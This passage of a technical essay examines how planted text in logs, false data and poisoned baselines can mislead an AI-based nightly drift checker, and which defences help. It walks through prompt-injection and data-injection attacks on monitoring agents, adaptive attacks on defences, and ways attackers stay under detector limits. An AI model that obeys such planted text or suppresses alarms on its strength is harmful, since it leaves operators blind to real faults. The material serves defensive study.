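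The success rate for a single attempt understates the risk from a persistent attacker, who loses almost nothing when a request fails. At 3 percent per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 23 attempts if the attempts were independent. This calculation exaggerates the danger, because attempts resemble one another. At 17.8 percent per attempt, independent attacks on Opus 4.6 would have had a success rate above 90 percent after 12 attempts, but the measured rate was still below 80 percent after 200. In some situations, attacks evidently keep failing even after many attempts.

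A low score can also mean that a test has become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests, so it trained an AI attacker to find new weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and the same caution applies here. None of these rates covers Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

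The attacks that fooled GPT-4o would very probably fail far more often against a checker built on one of the strongest models. But a company that checks a thousand metrics every night has a reason to choose a cheap model, which may be an old one. The safety of the shop's checker depends on the model it uses, so the shop should test that model on text planted in its own logs.

### A checker that can only report

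If the checker has no tool for running commands, no planted text can make it run one. This protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists injections, so it is much stronger than the instruction that Llama disobeyed. An attacker can still try to change what the checker reports.

Instructions planted in logs can make a checker recommend something harmful. Pasquini and colleagues counted a harmful recommendation as a successful attack, so their 90 percent success rate applies to agents that only advise people as well as to those that act. An engineer reading the report might question a strange repair, but Sentry's Seer passed its recommendation to another agent that carried it out. Limiting a checker to writing reports is therefore useful only if nothing acts on those reports automatically.

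The attacker can also try to stop the checker from raising an alarm. Suppose an intruder is copying the shop's customer records a few at a time, so outgoing traffic slowly rises. A drift checker should catch this kind of change, but the intruder could plant an innocent explanation in the logs, and the checker might accept it and report a normal night.

None of these experiments tested whether planted text can hide a real fault. Pasquini and colleagues attacked healthy applications, so they measured only whether the text could create a false diagnosis, and Shah scored only commands. Hiding a fault may be harder, because the text has to explain away real evidence. But the mechanism is much the same, since the attacker again offers a false cause, this time without a repair. The checker's task may even make the attack easier, since the model is already looking for an explanation of any rise.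 Outsiders shouldn't be able to write in the change log, but a model that also searches the ordinary logs may find an explanation that an outsider planted there.

A missing warning is also harder for people to notice than a harmful recommendation. An engineer can examine and reject the recommendation, but a false "normal" looks like the several hundred true ones before it. This matters less with a sudden failure, because customers will soon complain. With slow drift, the checker's warning may be the only one anyone gets before the crash.

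The shop's leak should have produced a warning on 24 October, 36 days before memory ran out. Suppose an attacker who wants the shop to fail plants a false explanation in the logs that day. If the log store keeps entries for 30 days and the checker reads and accepts this one every night, the first warning would come around 23 November and leave the engineers six days to find the fault, unless the attacker had planted another entry by then.

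## Keeping planted text from steering the checker

A planted explanation can delay a warning only if the shop's software stores it, the checker reads it, the model treats it as true and the engineers receive the wrong report. The company can intervene at any of these steps, and earlier interventions depend less on the model's judgement.

### Before the text is stored

The shop's engineers need failed usernames and web addresses to investigate faults, so the shop has a reason to keep recording what visitors type. Length limits help a little, because a convincing false diagnosis won't fit in a 20-character username, but web addresses often need hundreds of characters.

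The alternative is to keep visitors' text apart from everything else. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) describes an agent that investigates anyone who opens a decoy, a storage folder of fake company files that no employee has a reason to touch. Each log entry is divided into fields that the cloud provider writes, such as the time, account, action and error code, and fields that the client supplies, such as a file name or browser name. The software groups entries into sessions using only the provider's fields, so intruders can't affect the grouping through the text they supply. Manivannan and Alharthi also specify how to shorten and neutralise the client's fields before a model reads them, but their prototype doesn't do this, and they didn't test it against planted instructions.

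The shop could store the two kinds of field in separate tables and give the checker a database account that can read only the first. This defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack, because the checker can't open the table that holds the planted sentence. But many programs mix the two kinds in one message, such as "User anna77 is not registered". Separating them means changing the code that writes the message, which the shop may not be able to do if it bought the program from another company.

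### Replacing outsiders' text with labels

AIOpsShield, a defence that Pasquini and colleagues built against their own attacks, works on mixed messages without any change to the programs that write them. It relies on the fact that a program produces a limited range of messages, most with a regular structure. The company prepares it before the checker goes into service:

1. A crawler records which pages, forms and other public entry points accept input. Engineers add any that it missed.
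2. Another program sends requests with a marker string in every field it can fill. Many of these requests fail, so the shop's software logs them.
3. AIOpsShield collects the resulting logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker, including versions with different capitals or a common encoding. Wherever the marker appears, an outsider can write.
4. For each kind of entry that contains the marker, AIOpsShield derives a template that separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary. It marks the parts that held the marker as untrusted.

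For loosely structured entries, a language model writes the template. Its input is five copies of the entry, each with random characters in place of the marker, so the template doesn't depend on the marker's form. An ordinary program then tests the template and returns it to the model with an error message if it fails. Pasquini and colleagues still recommend that a person check the result.

When the checker later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield compares each entry with the templates and replaces the untrusted parts with labels. If someone has typed a false diagnosis as a username, the checker reads only "User#12 is not registered". The original entry stays in the store for engineers.

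The preparation produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel booking system and 132 for the online shop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their earlier attacks, and none succeeded, because AIOpsShield removed every planted text before the agent read it. AIOpsShield removes honest usernames too, so it doesn't have to classify texts as malicious or harmless. This makes it a stronger kind of protection than the commercial filters that missed the same attacks.

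The defence can fail if the preparation misses an entry point for planted text. An entry that matches no template reaches the model unchanged, so a software update that adds a new kind of error message could let planted text through. The shop should repeat the preparation after every update, and a stricter defence could withhold unmatched entries. Pasquini and colleagues also acknowledge that some telemetry may be too unstructured for templates, and that the defence can't stop stronger attackers who corrupt the agent's tools or its other sources of information.

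AIOpsShield gives the same value the same label in every run, so it has to keep a table of values and labels between runs, even if the checker itself is memoryless. An engineer who compares Monday's report with Friday's needs User#12 to be the same visitor in both, and anyone who replays an old run from the raw logs needs the table as it was that night. Outsiders can also make the table grow, since every new username adds a row. The shop could avoid the table by computing each label from the value and a secret key, much as Manivannan and Alharthi propose for comparing client-supplied fields. The same username would always produce the same code, and the shop would have to keep only the key.

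### What the labels hide

Pasquini and colleagues tested whether labels made an agent less useful when there was no attack. The agent, Flash with GPT-4.1, attempted 12 tasks three times each. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs with the original telemetry and 17 of 36 with labels.

This evidence is encouraging but weak. The agent failed five of the tasks every time, with or without labels, so labels could have lowered its success rate only on the other seven. The 12 tasks also involved only two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured port and an unregistered database user, and neither is a slow drift that appears in visitors' text.

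Suppose the online shop has a feature that adds a code to the web address for every product a customer views. As the shop adds products, the codes get longer. The longest addresses start at 1,400 characters and grow by 10 a day, and the server rejects any address over 2,000. After 60 days, it starts rejecting requests from the customers who view the most products. A model that read the raw addresses might notice them getting longer. With AIOpsShield, it reads "Url#5120" on the first day and "Url#9377" on the last, which hides the trend.

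Stable labels preserve some drift in outsiders' text. If one version of a browser causes more and more failed payments, and every copy identifies itself the same way, its label will appear more often. But the label doesn't show how long the original text was, which alphabet it used or whether two values were nearly the same. If a faulty checkout page rejected customers with accented letters in their names, the labels would hide those letters.

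The shop can recover much of this by having an ordinary program measure the text before AIOpsShield replaces it. The program could report the length of each address, the share of names with accented letters, and the browser family, chosen from a fixed list. A length of up to 2,000 characters takes 11 bits, far too few to carry a false diagnosis. As with other computed statistics, someone has to think of measuring length in advance, so the shop still needs to search the raw text separately from time to time. That search should report only to engineers and not influence the nightly verdict.

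Labels also hide the attack. Pasquini and colleagues' agent recognised standard prompt injections as malicious and suggested countermeasures, but an agent that sees only the label "User#12" can't do this. Manivannan and Alharthi argue that planted text should appear in the final report, because suppressing evidence is also a failure. To preserve that evidence, the program that applies the labels could send engineers any username that contains a whole sentence.

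### Telling the model what not to trust

Many companies will let some raw text through and try to make the model treat it as data. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested how well this works for security logs in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. They gave GPT-4o-mini artificial log entries and asked it to classify each one, summarise it or recommend a response. The attacker wanted the model to treat a real intrusion as harmless, much like persuading a drift checker that a real leak is normal.

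They compared four kinds of planted text: direct orders to ignore earlier instructions, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's structure, and text that looked encoded. They tested each kind in four set-ups. The first had no defence. The second put each field between tags and told the model that field values were untrusted data. The third added a filter that removed suspicious words, and the fourth instead limited the model's output to a few fixed answers. With three tasks, this made 48 conditions, each with 200 entries, of which 120 recorded intrusions and contained planted text.

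The table gives success rates in percent. The last column, calculated from the published rates, is for an attacker who uses the most successful kind of text for each task.

| Defence | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending | Average | Average with the best attack for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 38 | 21 | 26.6 | 68 |
| Tags and a warning | 8 | 31 | 13 | 17.3 | 43 |
| Tags, warning and word filter | 11 | 19 | 9 | 13.2 | 26 |
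| Tags, warning and fixed answers | 12 | 16 | 8 | 11.8 | 30 |

The fall from 26.6 to 11.8 percent overstates how well the defences work, because the averages include attacks a real attacker wouldn't use: encoded-looking text, which never worked, and direct orders, which never worked against classification and rarely worked elsewhere. Against the best attack for each task, fixed answers did no better than the word filter, and the difference between 26 and 30 percent is small enough to be chance. Pandey and Bhujang didn't test those two defences together.

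Adding a defence could also make a particular attack more successful. False claims of authority misled the undefended classifier 68 percent of the time. Tags and a warning cut this to 15 percent, but adding fixed answers raised it to 33 percent. Limiting the answers can't help if the model accepts the false claim before choosing an answer.

Summaries were the most vulnerable because a model can mislead the reader without stating anything false. Imitations of the log's structure succeeded in 96 percent of undefended summaries, yet none of those summaries explicitly called the intrusion benign. They left it out, played it down or suggested that no action was needed. A program that searched the reports for the word "benign" would have missed them all. The comparison with labels is somewhat uneven because a summary can fail in more ways than a label can. Still, it supports having the shop's checker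 give its verdict as a fixed code and treating any written explanation as less reliable.

All these figures come from one small model reading artificial logs. They show that the defences can fail, but not how often they would fail with another model. Pandey and Bhujang's experiment shows how risky such an extrapolation can be. The simulated analyst they built from earlier research predicted that direct orders would fool an undefended classifier 92 percent of the time, but the real rate was zero.

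Models of similar size can also react very differently. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on tickets, alerts and logs from imaginary computer networks, some with planted instructions to change a setting or reveal sensitive information. When the prompt marked the outside text as untrusted, Qwen2.5-7B still chose an unsafe action in 49 percent of the attacks, while Llama3.1-8B did so in about 1 percent. The shop would have to repeat such a test every time it changed models.

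### False data in trusted fields

Some planted text contains no instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies text that imitates a record's format, so that a model mistakes part of an outsider's comment for a field that trusted software wrote. In the shop, the model might read a username as a second log entry from the monitoring system.

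Ordinary programs can avoid this confusion by following strict formatting rules, but language models don't follow those rules exactly. In tests with JSON records that a program would have read correctly, the attack misled six models in 31 to 43 percent of cases. Removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from outsiders' text cut the rate to 3 percent or less. It also damaged legitimate text such as web addresses, and the models' accuracy on harmless records fell from between 81 and 85 percent to between 68 and 72 percent.

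Adding a random code to the name of every genuine field worked about as well and reduced accuracy less. The prompt includes an instruction to trust only fields with the code, which the attacker doesn't know. But when Choi and colleagues tried this with a complete agent, 29 percent of the attacks still succeeded. Most of these added a false item to a list that the agent then counted or summed. A checker that counts errors by reading log entries has the same weakness, so an ordinary program should count them from the stored records instead.

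### Alarms that the model can't cancel

The company can also check the output before anyone acts on it. Using another model for this didn't work well against false data. Choi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, which uses a model to judge whether an agent's actions still fit the user's request. It allowed 94 of 108 attacks and sent 14 to a person for review, giving the right reason in only one case. The agents were still doing their assigned task, but with false information, so their actions looked appropriate.

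A fixed rule is more useful for a drift checker. When the CUSUM passes its limit, an ordinary program can send the alarm to an engineer, and the model can suggest a cause but can't cancel the alarm. Under this rule, the engineers would have received the shop's warning on 24 October. The planted explanation that delayed the warning for a month could at most have attached a false cause to it.

The rule causes more false alarms, because the model can no longer dismiss a harmless rise. The shop can allow an exception if the model cites evidence that a program can verify, as Pandey and Bhujang recommend for any advice to do nothing. For example, the model could close an alarm by citing a change-log entry that predicted a 10-point rise in the monitored program's memory use. The verifying program would check that the entry exists, that the dates match and that the rise is no larger than predicted,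 so a sentence planted in a visitor's username couldn't close the alarm.

### Checkers that propose and never approve

Other defences limit what a model can do if planted text misleads it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the programmer Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which a privileged model chooses the actions and a quarantined model processes the untrusted text. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced a working version, CaMeL, in 2025. It also labels each value with its origin, and an ordinary program checks those labels against the company's rules before any tool call.

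*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's published results. On a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks, none of the injections CaMeL was built to stop succeeded. It completed 77 percent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. But CaMeL's designers explicitly don't try to prevent misleading text, such as a false summary, which is the main danger for a checker whose only output is a report.

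Choi and colleagues' false data exposed the same gap. Using GPT-5.2 and a similar set of tasks, they found that ordinary planted instructions almost never worked, even without an added defence, but false data worked about half the time. The table gives percentages for some of the defences they tried, including Progent, which applies rules to each tool call:

| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
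|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 86.5 |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7 | 83.3 |
| Progent | 22.2 | 81.4 |
| CaMeL, strict version | 0 | 36.5 |

Without its rules about where data may go, CaMeL let 25 percent of the attacks succeed, because the quarantined model extracted false values and the main model used them. CaMeL's strict version also tracks indirect influence, such as a decision that depended on untrusted text. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as before.

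The shop might lose less, because its checker does one narrow job and needs little outside text. The shop could also track where text comes from without adopting the whole system. It would mark any verdict that depended on raw log text, and could use a marked verdict to raise an alarm but never to close one.

Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published a catalogue of secure designs in 2025. In a related approach, plan-then-execute, the agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted data. A nightly checker can do this easily, since its designers can fix its first queries in advance. But fixing the plan doesn't protect the data the plan uses. In Choi and colleagues' tests, a plan-then-execute system reduced the success rate of false data only from 49 to 41 percent.

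If the shop lets its checker propose repairs, the approval should come from a source that planted text can't influence. Shayoni and colleagues tested this approach. Before a model could change a network setting, an ordinary program looked for a separate approval record with a change number, an open maintenance period, and the same tool, device and change as the model's request. A claim in a log that a manager had approved the change did not count as approval.

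Without a defence, the models took an unsafe action in 82.5 percent of 240 attacks. Asking the same model to review each proposal without seeing the outside text reduced this to 10 percent, and the gate reduced it to zero. The gate also let through all 30 legitimate changes, whereas a simple ban on changing settings blocked them all. The gate's zero rate follows almost directly from its design, since none of the attacks came with a valid approval record. This protection depends on attackers being unable to alter those records, so the checker shouldn't be able to write them either.

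A person who clicks "approve" is a weaker safeguard if the only evidence on the screen is the agent's own explanation. Choi and colleagues attacked three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which by default ask for permission before running a command. The agents repeated the attacker's false story as their reason for the request. The researchers expect many users would approve such a request, although they didn't test this with real users. An engineer at the shop should therefore see the original readings and the change log next to any proposed repair.

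### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these defences were tested against attacks that their designers already knew about. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to get around it. Narisetty and colleagues describe a study of twelve earlier defences that work by training the model, rewording its prompt or filtering text. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90 percent for most of the twelve.

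Rules enforced outside the model may hold up better, but there is much less evidence about them. Narisetty and colleagues, who themselves develop security tools for agents, tested Progent with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. It reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. They then disguised the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, hoping that the model that writes Progent's rules would allow it. Only 2.6 percent of these attacks succeeded, but that may be because the disguise made the instruction less forceful rather than because Progent is a strong defence. Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under standard attack from 45 to 27 percent, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

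There seems to be no published test of AIOpsShield against attackers who know how it works. Rewording the planted text shouldn't help them much, because the defence removes the text whatever it contains. They would have to find an entry point that the preparation missed or an entry that its template doesn't match. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the company has the advantage here, since it can read its own source code and the attacker usually can't. But an attacker could still mislead a drift checker without planting text, because ordinary requests change the error counts, traffic levels and memory readings that AIOpsShield passes on to the model.

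## False measurements, shifted baselines and missing records

An attacker who knows that the checker reads numbers can target them instead of the text. Suppose an intruder in the shop's network copies customer records every night, adding to outgoing traffic that normally averages 50 gigabytes a night with a standard deviation of 5. The intruder can gradually raise the level that counts as normal, stay just under the alarm limit, or tamper with the stored readings.

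### Raising the baseline

Baseline poisoning means feeding a monitor readings that shift its baseline until harmful behaviour passes as normal. The obvious target is a moving baseline. Say that the shop's monitor updates its baseline b after each night's reading x by the rule

new b = b + 0.05(x − b)

and raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations, or 15 gigabytes, from the baseline. The intruder watches the traffic and copies just enough to hold each night's total two standard deviations above the current baseline. No reading reaches the limit, but each one raises the baseline by 0.05 × 2, or 0.1 standard deviations. After 30 nights the baseline has risen by three standard deviations, from 50 gigabytes to 65. The total on the thirtieth night is 74.5 gigabytes, which would have raised an alarm on the first night. By then the intruder has taken about 520 gigabytes.

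An intruder who couldn't see the customers' traffic would have to go more slowly, because at this pace the normal variation in that traffic would push the total over the limit about one night in six.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how fast such an attack can shift the baseline. The paper's detector raises an alarm when a data point is too far from the average of earlier ones, so the fastest attack puts every point at the alarm limit. If each new point has a constant weight of 1/n, then i attack points shift the baseline by i/n times the distance to the limit. With a weight of 0.05, n is 20, so the fastest attack would shift the shop's baseline by three standard deviations in 20 nights.

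An average of all the readings ever collected is much harder to shift, because each new reading counts for less than the one before. If the attack begins after n honest readings, i attack readings shift this average by at most ln(1 + i/n) times the distance to the limit. For the shop:

| Baseline | Nights to shift it by 3 standard deviations | By 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, weight 0.05 | 20 | 40 |
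| Average of all readings, 100 of them honest | At least 172 | At least 639 |
| Fixed | Never | Never |

But the long average also adjusts very slowly to legitimate changes, such as an increase in customers.

Kloft and Laskov found a much tighter bound for attackers who supply only part of the data, because the honest points pull the baseline back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the data and D the baseline's shift, as a fraction of the distance to the limit. The attack points push the baseline in proportion to ν, and the honest points pull it back in proportion to (1 − ν)D, so on average the shift stalls at ν/(1 − ν). An attacker with 5 percent of the data can move the baseline only about 5 percent of the distance to the limit, however long the attack lasts.

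They compared this result with recorded web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. To get an attack accepted as normal, an attacker would have to supply 5.5 to 15.2 percent of the requests, depending on the attack. In simulation, one attack with a calculated threshold of 15.2 percent succeeded when the attacker supplied 16 percent of the requests and failed at 14 percent.

This limit would protect a baseline that the shop calculates from thousands of separate requests, unless the intruder can send a large share of them. It doesn't protect the shop's nightly total, because the intruder adds to every reading.

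### Gradual poisoning of a network monitor

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies poisoning of a detector for internet backbone networks. The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic across the network. It raises an alarm when traffic doesn't fit those patterns. The operators retrain it weekly on the previous week's data, after removing anything it flagged.

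Before flooding a victim with traffic, the attacker sends junk traffic along the same route. The junk increases the variability of the traffic more than its average, so the retrained detector treats large swings there as normal. The shop has the same weakness if it recalculates its standard deviation from recent nights. An intruder who copies records mainly on busy nights can widen the alarm limits without raising the average much.

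Rubinstein and colleagues used traffic from Abilene, an American research network, recorded every five minutes. They poisoned one week of training data, then simulated a flood on each of 144 routes in each of the following week's 2,016 time slots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which shares several authors with the original study, reports that the detector missed 3.67 percent of floods without poisoning. An attacker who could see only the traffic entering the route raised the miss rate to 28 percent by adding an average of 10 percent to the traffic on the route's links. With the same amount of added traffic, an attacker who knew all the network's traffic, including future traffic, raised it to 38 percent. Rubinstein and colleagues included this unrealistic attacker to find the limits of the method.

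In the gradual version, the attacker sends a little junk in the first week and more in each later week. The detector misses some of it and retrains on what it missed, so the next week's larger amount looks less unusual. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports preliminary results in which the attacker had a 50 percent chance of evading detection after three weeks of 5 percent growth. Huang and colleagues add that slower growth takes many more weeks but is harder to notice.

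The 2009 study tested gradual poisoning on simulated weeks of traffic with no long-term change, because real Abilene traffic changed too much for the detector to work consistently from week to week. The researchers argue that a detector has a serious weakness if it fails even when traffic is this stable. But the simulation can't show how well gradual poisoning would work on a real network, where legitimate changes in traffic might hide the attacker's added traffic or disrupt the attack.

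Their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, measures spread with medians instead of the usual variance, so a few extreme readings have little effect. It greatly reduced the attacker's success and lost very little accuracy on clean data. But medians only help while most readings are correct. If the shop's intruder raises every nightly total by 10 gigabytes, the median rises by 10 gigabytes too.

Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, and switching off updates if they would cause too many false alarms. Before accepting a new baseline, the shop can have an ordinary program test it on stored readings from a period when someone confirmed that the shop was healthy. With the original baseline, about one healthy reading in 370 falls outside the limits. After 15 nights of poisoning, about one in 15 would, and after 30 nights half would, because the lower limit would have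 risen to the old average. The program should therefore reject the new baseline long before the attack is complete, provided the intruder wasn't already active in the healthy period.

### How much a silent CUSUM allows

With a fixed baseline, the intruder can't change what counts as normal but can still try to stay under the limit. A CUSUM, the running total of deviations beyond an allowance, caps how much the intruder can take this way.

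With an allowance of k, S_t is never smaller than S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k, because the return to zero can only raise it. Adding this up over n readings, starting from zero, gives

S_n ≥ (x_1 − μ) + (x_2 − μ) + … + (x_n − μ) − nk

If there has been no alarm, S_n is at most h. Therefore

total excess over n readings ≤ nk + h

With the usual settings of k = 0.5 and h = 5, the total over 30 nights can be at most 20 standard deviations above normal, or 100 gigabytes. The same intruder took about 520 gigabytes under the moving baseline. Changing the timing doesn't raise the limit, because the intruder can use up h in one night or spread it over a month, but after that has only k, or 2.5 gigabytes, for each night.

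The total also varies with the customers' own traffic, so the intruder can take more in a month when their traffic is low. Over 30 nights, chance variation in that traffic would typically raise or lower the total by about 27 gigabytes.

A moving baseline gives no such ceiling, even with a CUSUM. The intruder can hold every reading exactly k above the current baseline, which keeps the CUSUM at zero while the baseline rises by 0.05k a night. In a year, the total excess over the original level would reach about 9,200 gigabytes, compared with at most 940 under a fixed baseline. The gap keeps widening, because the excess grows roughly with the square of the time under a moving baseline and only in proportion to the time under a fixed one.

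Even the fixed baseline may allow too much. If a customer record takes up one kilobyte, 2.5 gigabytes can hold 2.5 million records, far more than a small shop has. The shop needs a metric that measures the harm more directly and varies less from night to night. If staff accounts normally open 200 customer records a night, with a standard deviation of 20, the ceiling over 30 nights is 400 extra records.

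### Attackers who know the detector

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) tested detectors against attackers of this kind. The detectors predict each measurement from a model of the plant and test the difference between prediction and measurement. One detector, which used a CUSUM test, caught every ordinary attack. The researchers then assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the alarm limit, and always stays below that limit. Because this attacker is never caught, the percentage of attacks detected is useless as a score. The researchers instead measured how far the attacker could push the plant in a given time, and compared detectors with the same average time between false alarms.

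Urbina and colleagues ran one experiment on a water tank in a room-sized treatment plant. The attacker reported that the water was rising more slowly than it really was, so the inlet closed too late. The tank would overflow if the true level was 0.3 metres above the reported level when the inlet closed. A test of single readings prevented an overflow only when the researchers made it so sensitive that it raised many false alarms. A CUSUM test prevented any overflow while raising a false alarm about once every 170 minutes. That is more than eight a day, which the researchers call tolerable, but the shop's engineers would probably stop responding to them.

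The CUSUM did better because it limits the running total of deviations. A test of single readings lets an attacker shift every reading by up to the full alarm limit, but once a CUSUM is at its limit, the attacker can shift each reading only by the allowance. In the plant, in real data from a large American water utility and in simulations of a power grid, tests that used past readings generally left attackers less room than tests of single readings. Most of the earlier research reviewed had used single readings.

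A better model of the plant also helps. In another experiment, the attacker tried to make the water acidic enough to damage the equipment. This took more than five minutes against the best model and less than three against two simpler ones. All the models only delayed the attack, which gave the operators more time.

Correlations between signals may offer a further defence. In the water utility's data, some signals rose and fell together almost perfectly. A model that used these correlations reduced how much an attacker who controlled only one of the signals could falsify without being detected.

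The shop can get a similar benefit from an independent measurement. Its hosting company also meters outgoing traffic, and the difference between the two figures might normally have a standard deviation of only 0.5 gigabytes. An intruder who falsifies the shop's own figure has to keep it close to the hosting company's. With a CUSUM on the difference, the intruder could hide at most 10 gigabytes over 30 nights. The measurements have to be independent, because if the shop's server collects both figures, one break-in can falsify both. Urbina and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls every sensor, and every device that acts on the plant, can drive it into a dangerous state without the readings showing it.

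### False reports of success

An attacker can also mislead an agent that learns from stored results by sending it false ones. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have worked before. An attacker falsely reports that a secure library failed and that a malicious one succeeded, and the agent then recommends the malicious library to other users. The attack requires no planted instructions, and each report can look entirely normal. The scenario is an illustration, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how often the attack would work.

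An invented example shows how few false reports the attack could need. Suppose the secure library has 1,000 honest reports, of which 980 are successes. An attacker adds 500 false failures, which lowers the library's success rate from 98 percent to 65. Another 40 false reports give the malicious library a perfect score. If all the false reports came from one source, and the agent counted at most ten reports per source for each library, the secure library's rate would return to 97 percent. The malicious library would still have a perfect score, from ten reports, so the agent should also require results from many independent sources before it compares libraries.

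Zhang and colleagues recommend looking for a single customer or access key that supplies most of the bad results, for example 90 percent of a tool's failures. They also recommend comparing the events each program sent with those the store received, and checking for unauthorised changes to the definition of success. An attacker who can change that definition doesn't need to send false reports. In their example, someone changes the definition of success from the web code 200, which means that a request worked, to 404, which means "not found".

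The same attack could affect a checker that chooses repairs by their past results. If a program reports its own recovery after a restart, an intruder who controls the program can make useless restarts look successful. The shop should judge the repair by something the program doesn't report, such as whether customers' orders are going through.

### Deleted, delayed and buried records

An intruder who gets into the trend store can tamper with the history itself:

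| Tampering | What the checker sees | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting high readings | A flatter trend with gaps | A count of expected readings |
| Lowering stored readings | A flatter trend without gaps | Fingerprints kept elsewhere |
| Holding readings back | The trend as it was some days ago | Arrival times |
| Flooding the store | Too many records, or too little history | Separate limits for each source |

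Readings also go missing for innocent reasons, so a few gaps don't prove tampering. But the shop can run a CUSUM on the number missing each day. If 2 percent of a day's 1,440 readings normally go missing at random, that is about 29 a day, with a standard deviation of about 5. An intruder who deleted another 14 a day would set off the alarm in about three days.

Long histories are a good defence against short delays. If the intruder holds a reading back until after the nightly run, a checker that reads the last sixty days will see it the next night, while one that reads only the latest day may never see it. A constant delay of ten days is more serious because it makes every warning ten days late. If the store keeps arrival times for replay, they will also reveal the delay.

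Flooding works best against stores that delete their oldest records when full. Suppose the shop has room for 60 gigabytes of logs and normally adds one gigabyte a day, so it keeps 60 days of history. An attacker who causes another nine gigabytes a day cuts that history to six days without deleting anything. The shop can prevent this by storing nightly readings separately from logs and reserving space for entries that its own software writes. Kloft and Laskov mention a cruder use of flooding, where an attacker causes so many false alarms that the operators turn the detector off.

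### Hash chains and trees

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. If anyone changes a single digit of the data, the fingerprint changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make different data with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new record and the fingerprint before it:

F_t = H(F_(t−1), record t)

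Suppose the intruder changes the traffic for night 24 from 75 gigabytes to 55. The fingerprint F_24 no longer matches the record. If the intruder recalculates F_24, then F_25 doesn't match, and so on to the end of the chain. But an intruder who controls the store can recalculate the whole chain, so the shop has to keep the latest fingerprint outside the store, for example by sending it to an engineer every night.

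In 1999, the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a way to protect old entries even if an intruder takes over the machine that writes the log. The machine starts with a secret key, and a separate trusted machine keeps a copy. For each entry, the logging machine does the following:

1. It adds the entry to the hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to calculate a verification code for the new fingerprint.
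3. It replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old one.

An intruder who breaks in on night 40 finds only that night's key. Nobody can run a hash function backward, so the intruder can't recover earlier keys or forge codes for the first 39 nights. The trusted machine can calculate all the keys from the first one and check every entry. From night 40 onward, the intruder can write anything. The intruder can also delete the newest entries, and the shorter chain will still be valid. To detect this, someone outside has to know how many entries there should be.

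Checking one old entry in a long chain can require a lot of data. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach addressed this in 2009 with a log based on a Merkle tree. The computer hashes each record to produce a fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one fingerprint, called the root, remains. Eight records produce eight fingerprints, then four, two and one.

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the store supplies the fingerprints of record 4, of the pair 1 and 2, and of the group 5 to 8. The checking program combines them with record 3 in order and compares the result with the root it already has. Doubling the number of records adds only one fingerprint to the proof, so a million records require about 20. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's proof was 3 kilobytes, while a simple chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

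An engineer can also use the tree to check that the store has only added records. Suppose the engineer saved the root when there were four records, and there are now eight. The old root is the fingerprint of records 1 to 4, which make up the first half of the new tree. The store supplies the fingerprint of records 5 to 8, and the engineer's program combines it with the old root. If the result equals the new root, nobody has changed the first four records. Crosby and Wallach also showed how a store can delete old records under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else, which suits a trend store that can't keep everything.

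Public transparency logs now use trees of this kind to record the certificates that browsers use to verify websites. An operator could still cheat by showing different roots to different people, so outside parties have to compare the roots they receive. The shop can keep its readings private and send only a 32-byte root to one or two outside companies every night. Before each run, an ordinary program checks the stored history against that root, and if they don't match, the checker reports that it can't judge the trend.

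These methods can detect changes made to a record after the store fingerprinted it, but not whether the record was true when it arrived. A false report of success still gets a valid fingerprint. The readings in the baseline-poisoning example are even true, because the intruder did send that much data. A reading that never reached the store has no fingerprint, so the shop still needs a count of the readings it expected.

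### Keeping a system away from its own telemetry

The shop's server should send each reading immediately to a separate machine, through an account that can add records but can't change or delete them. An intruder who takes over the server can then send false readings from that moment, but can't alter the records from before the break-in. This matters a lot for slow drift, because the checker can still compare the false readings with a true reference period.

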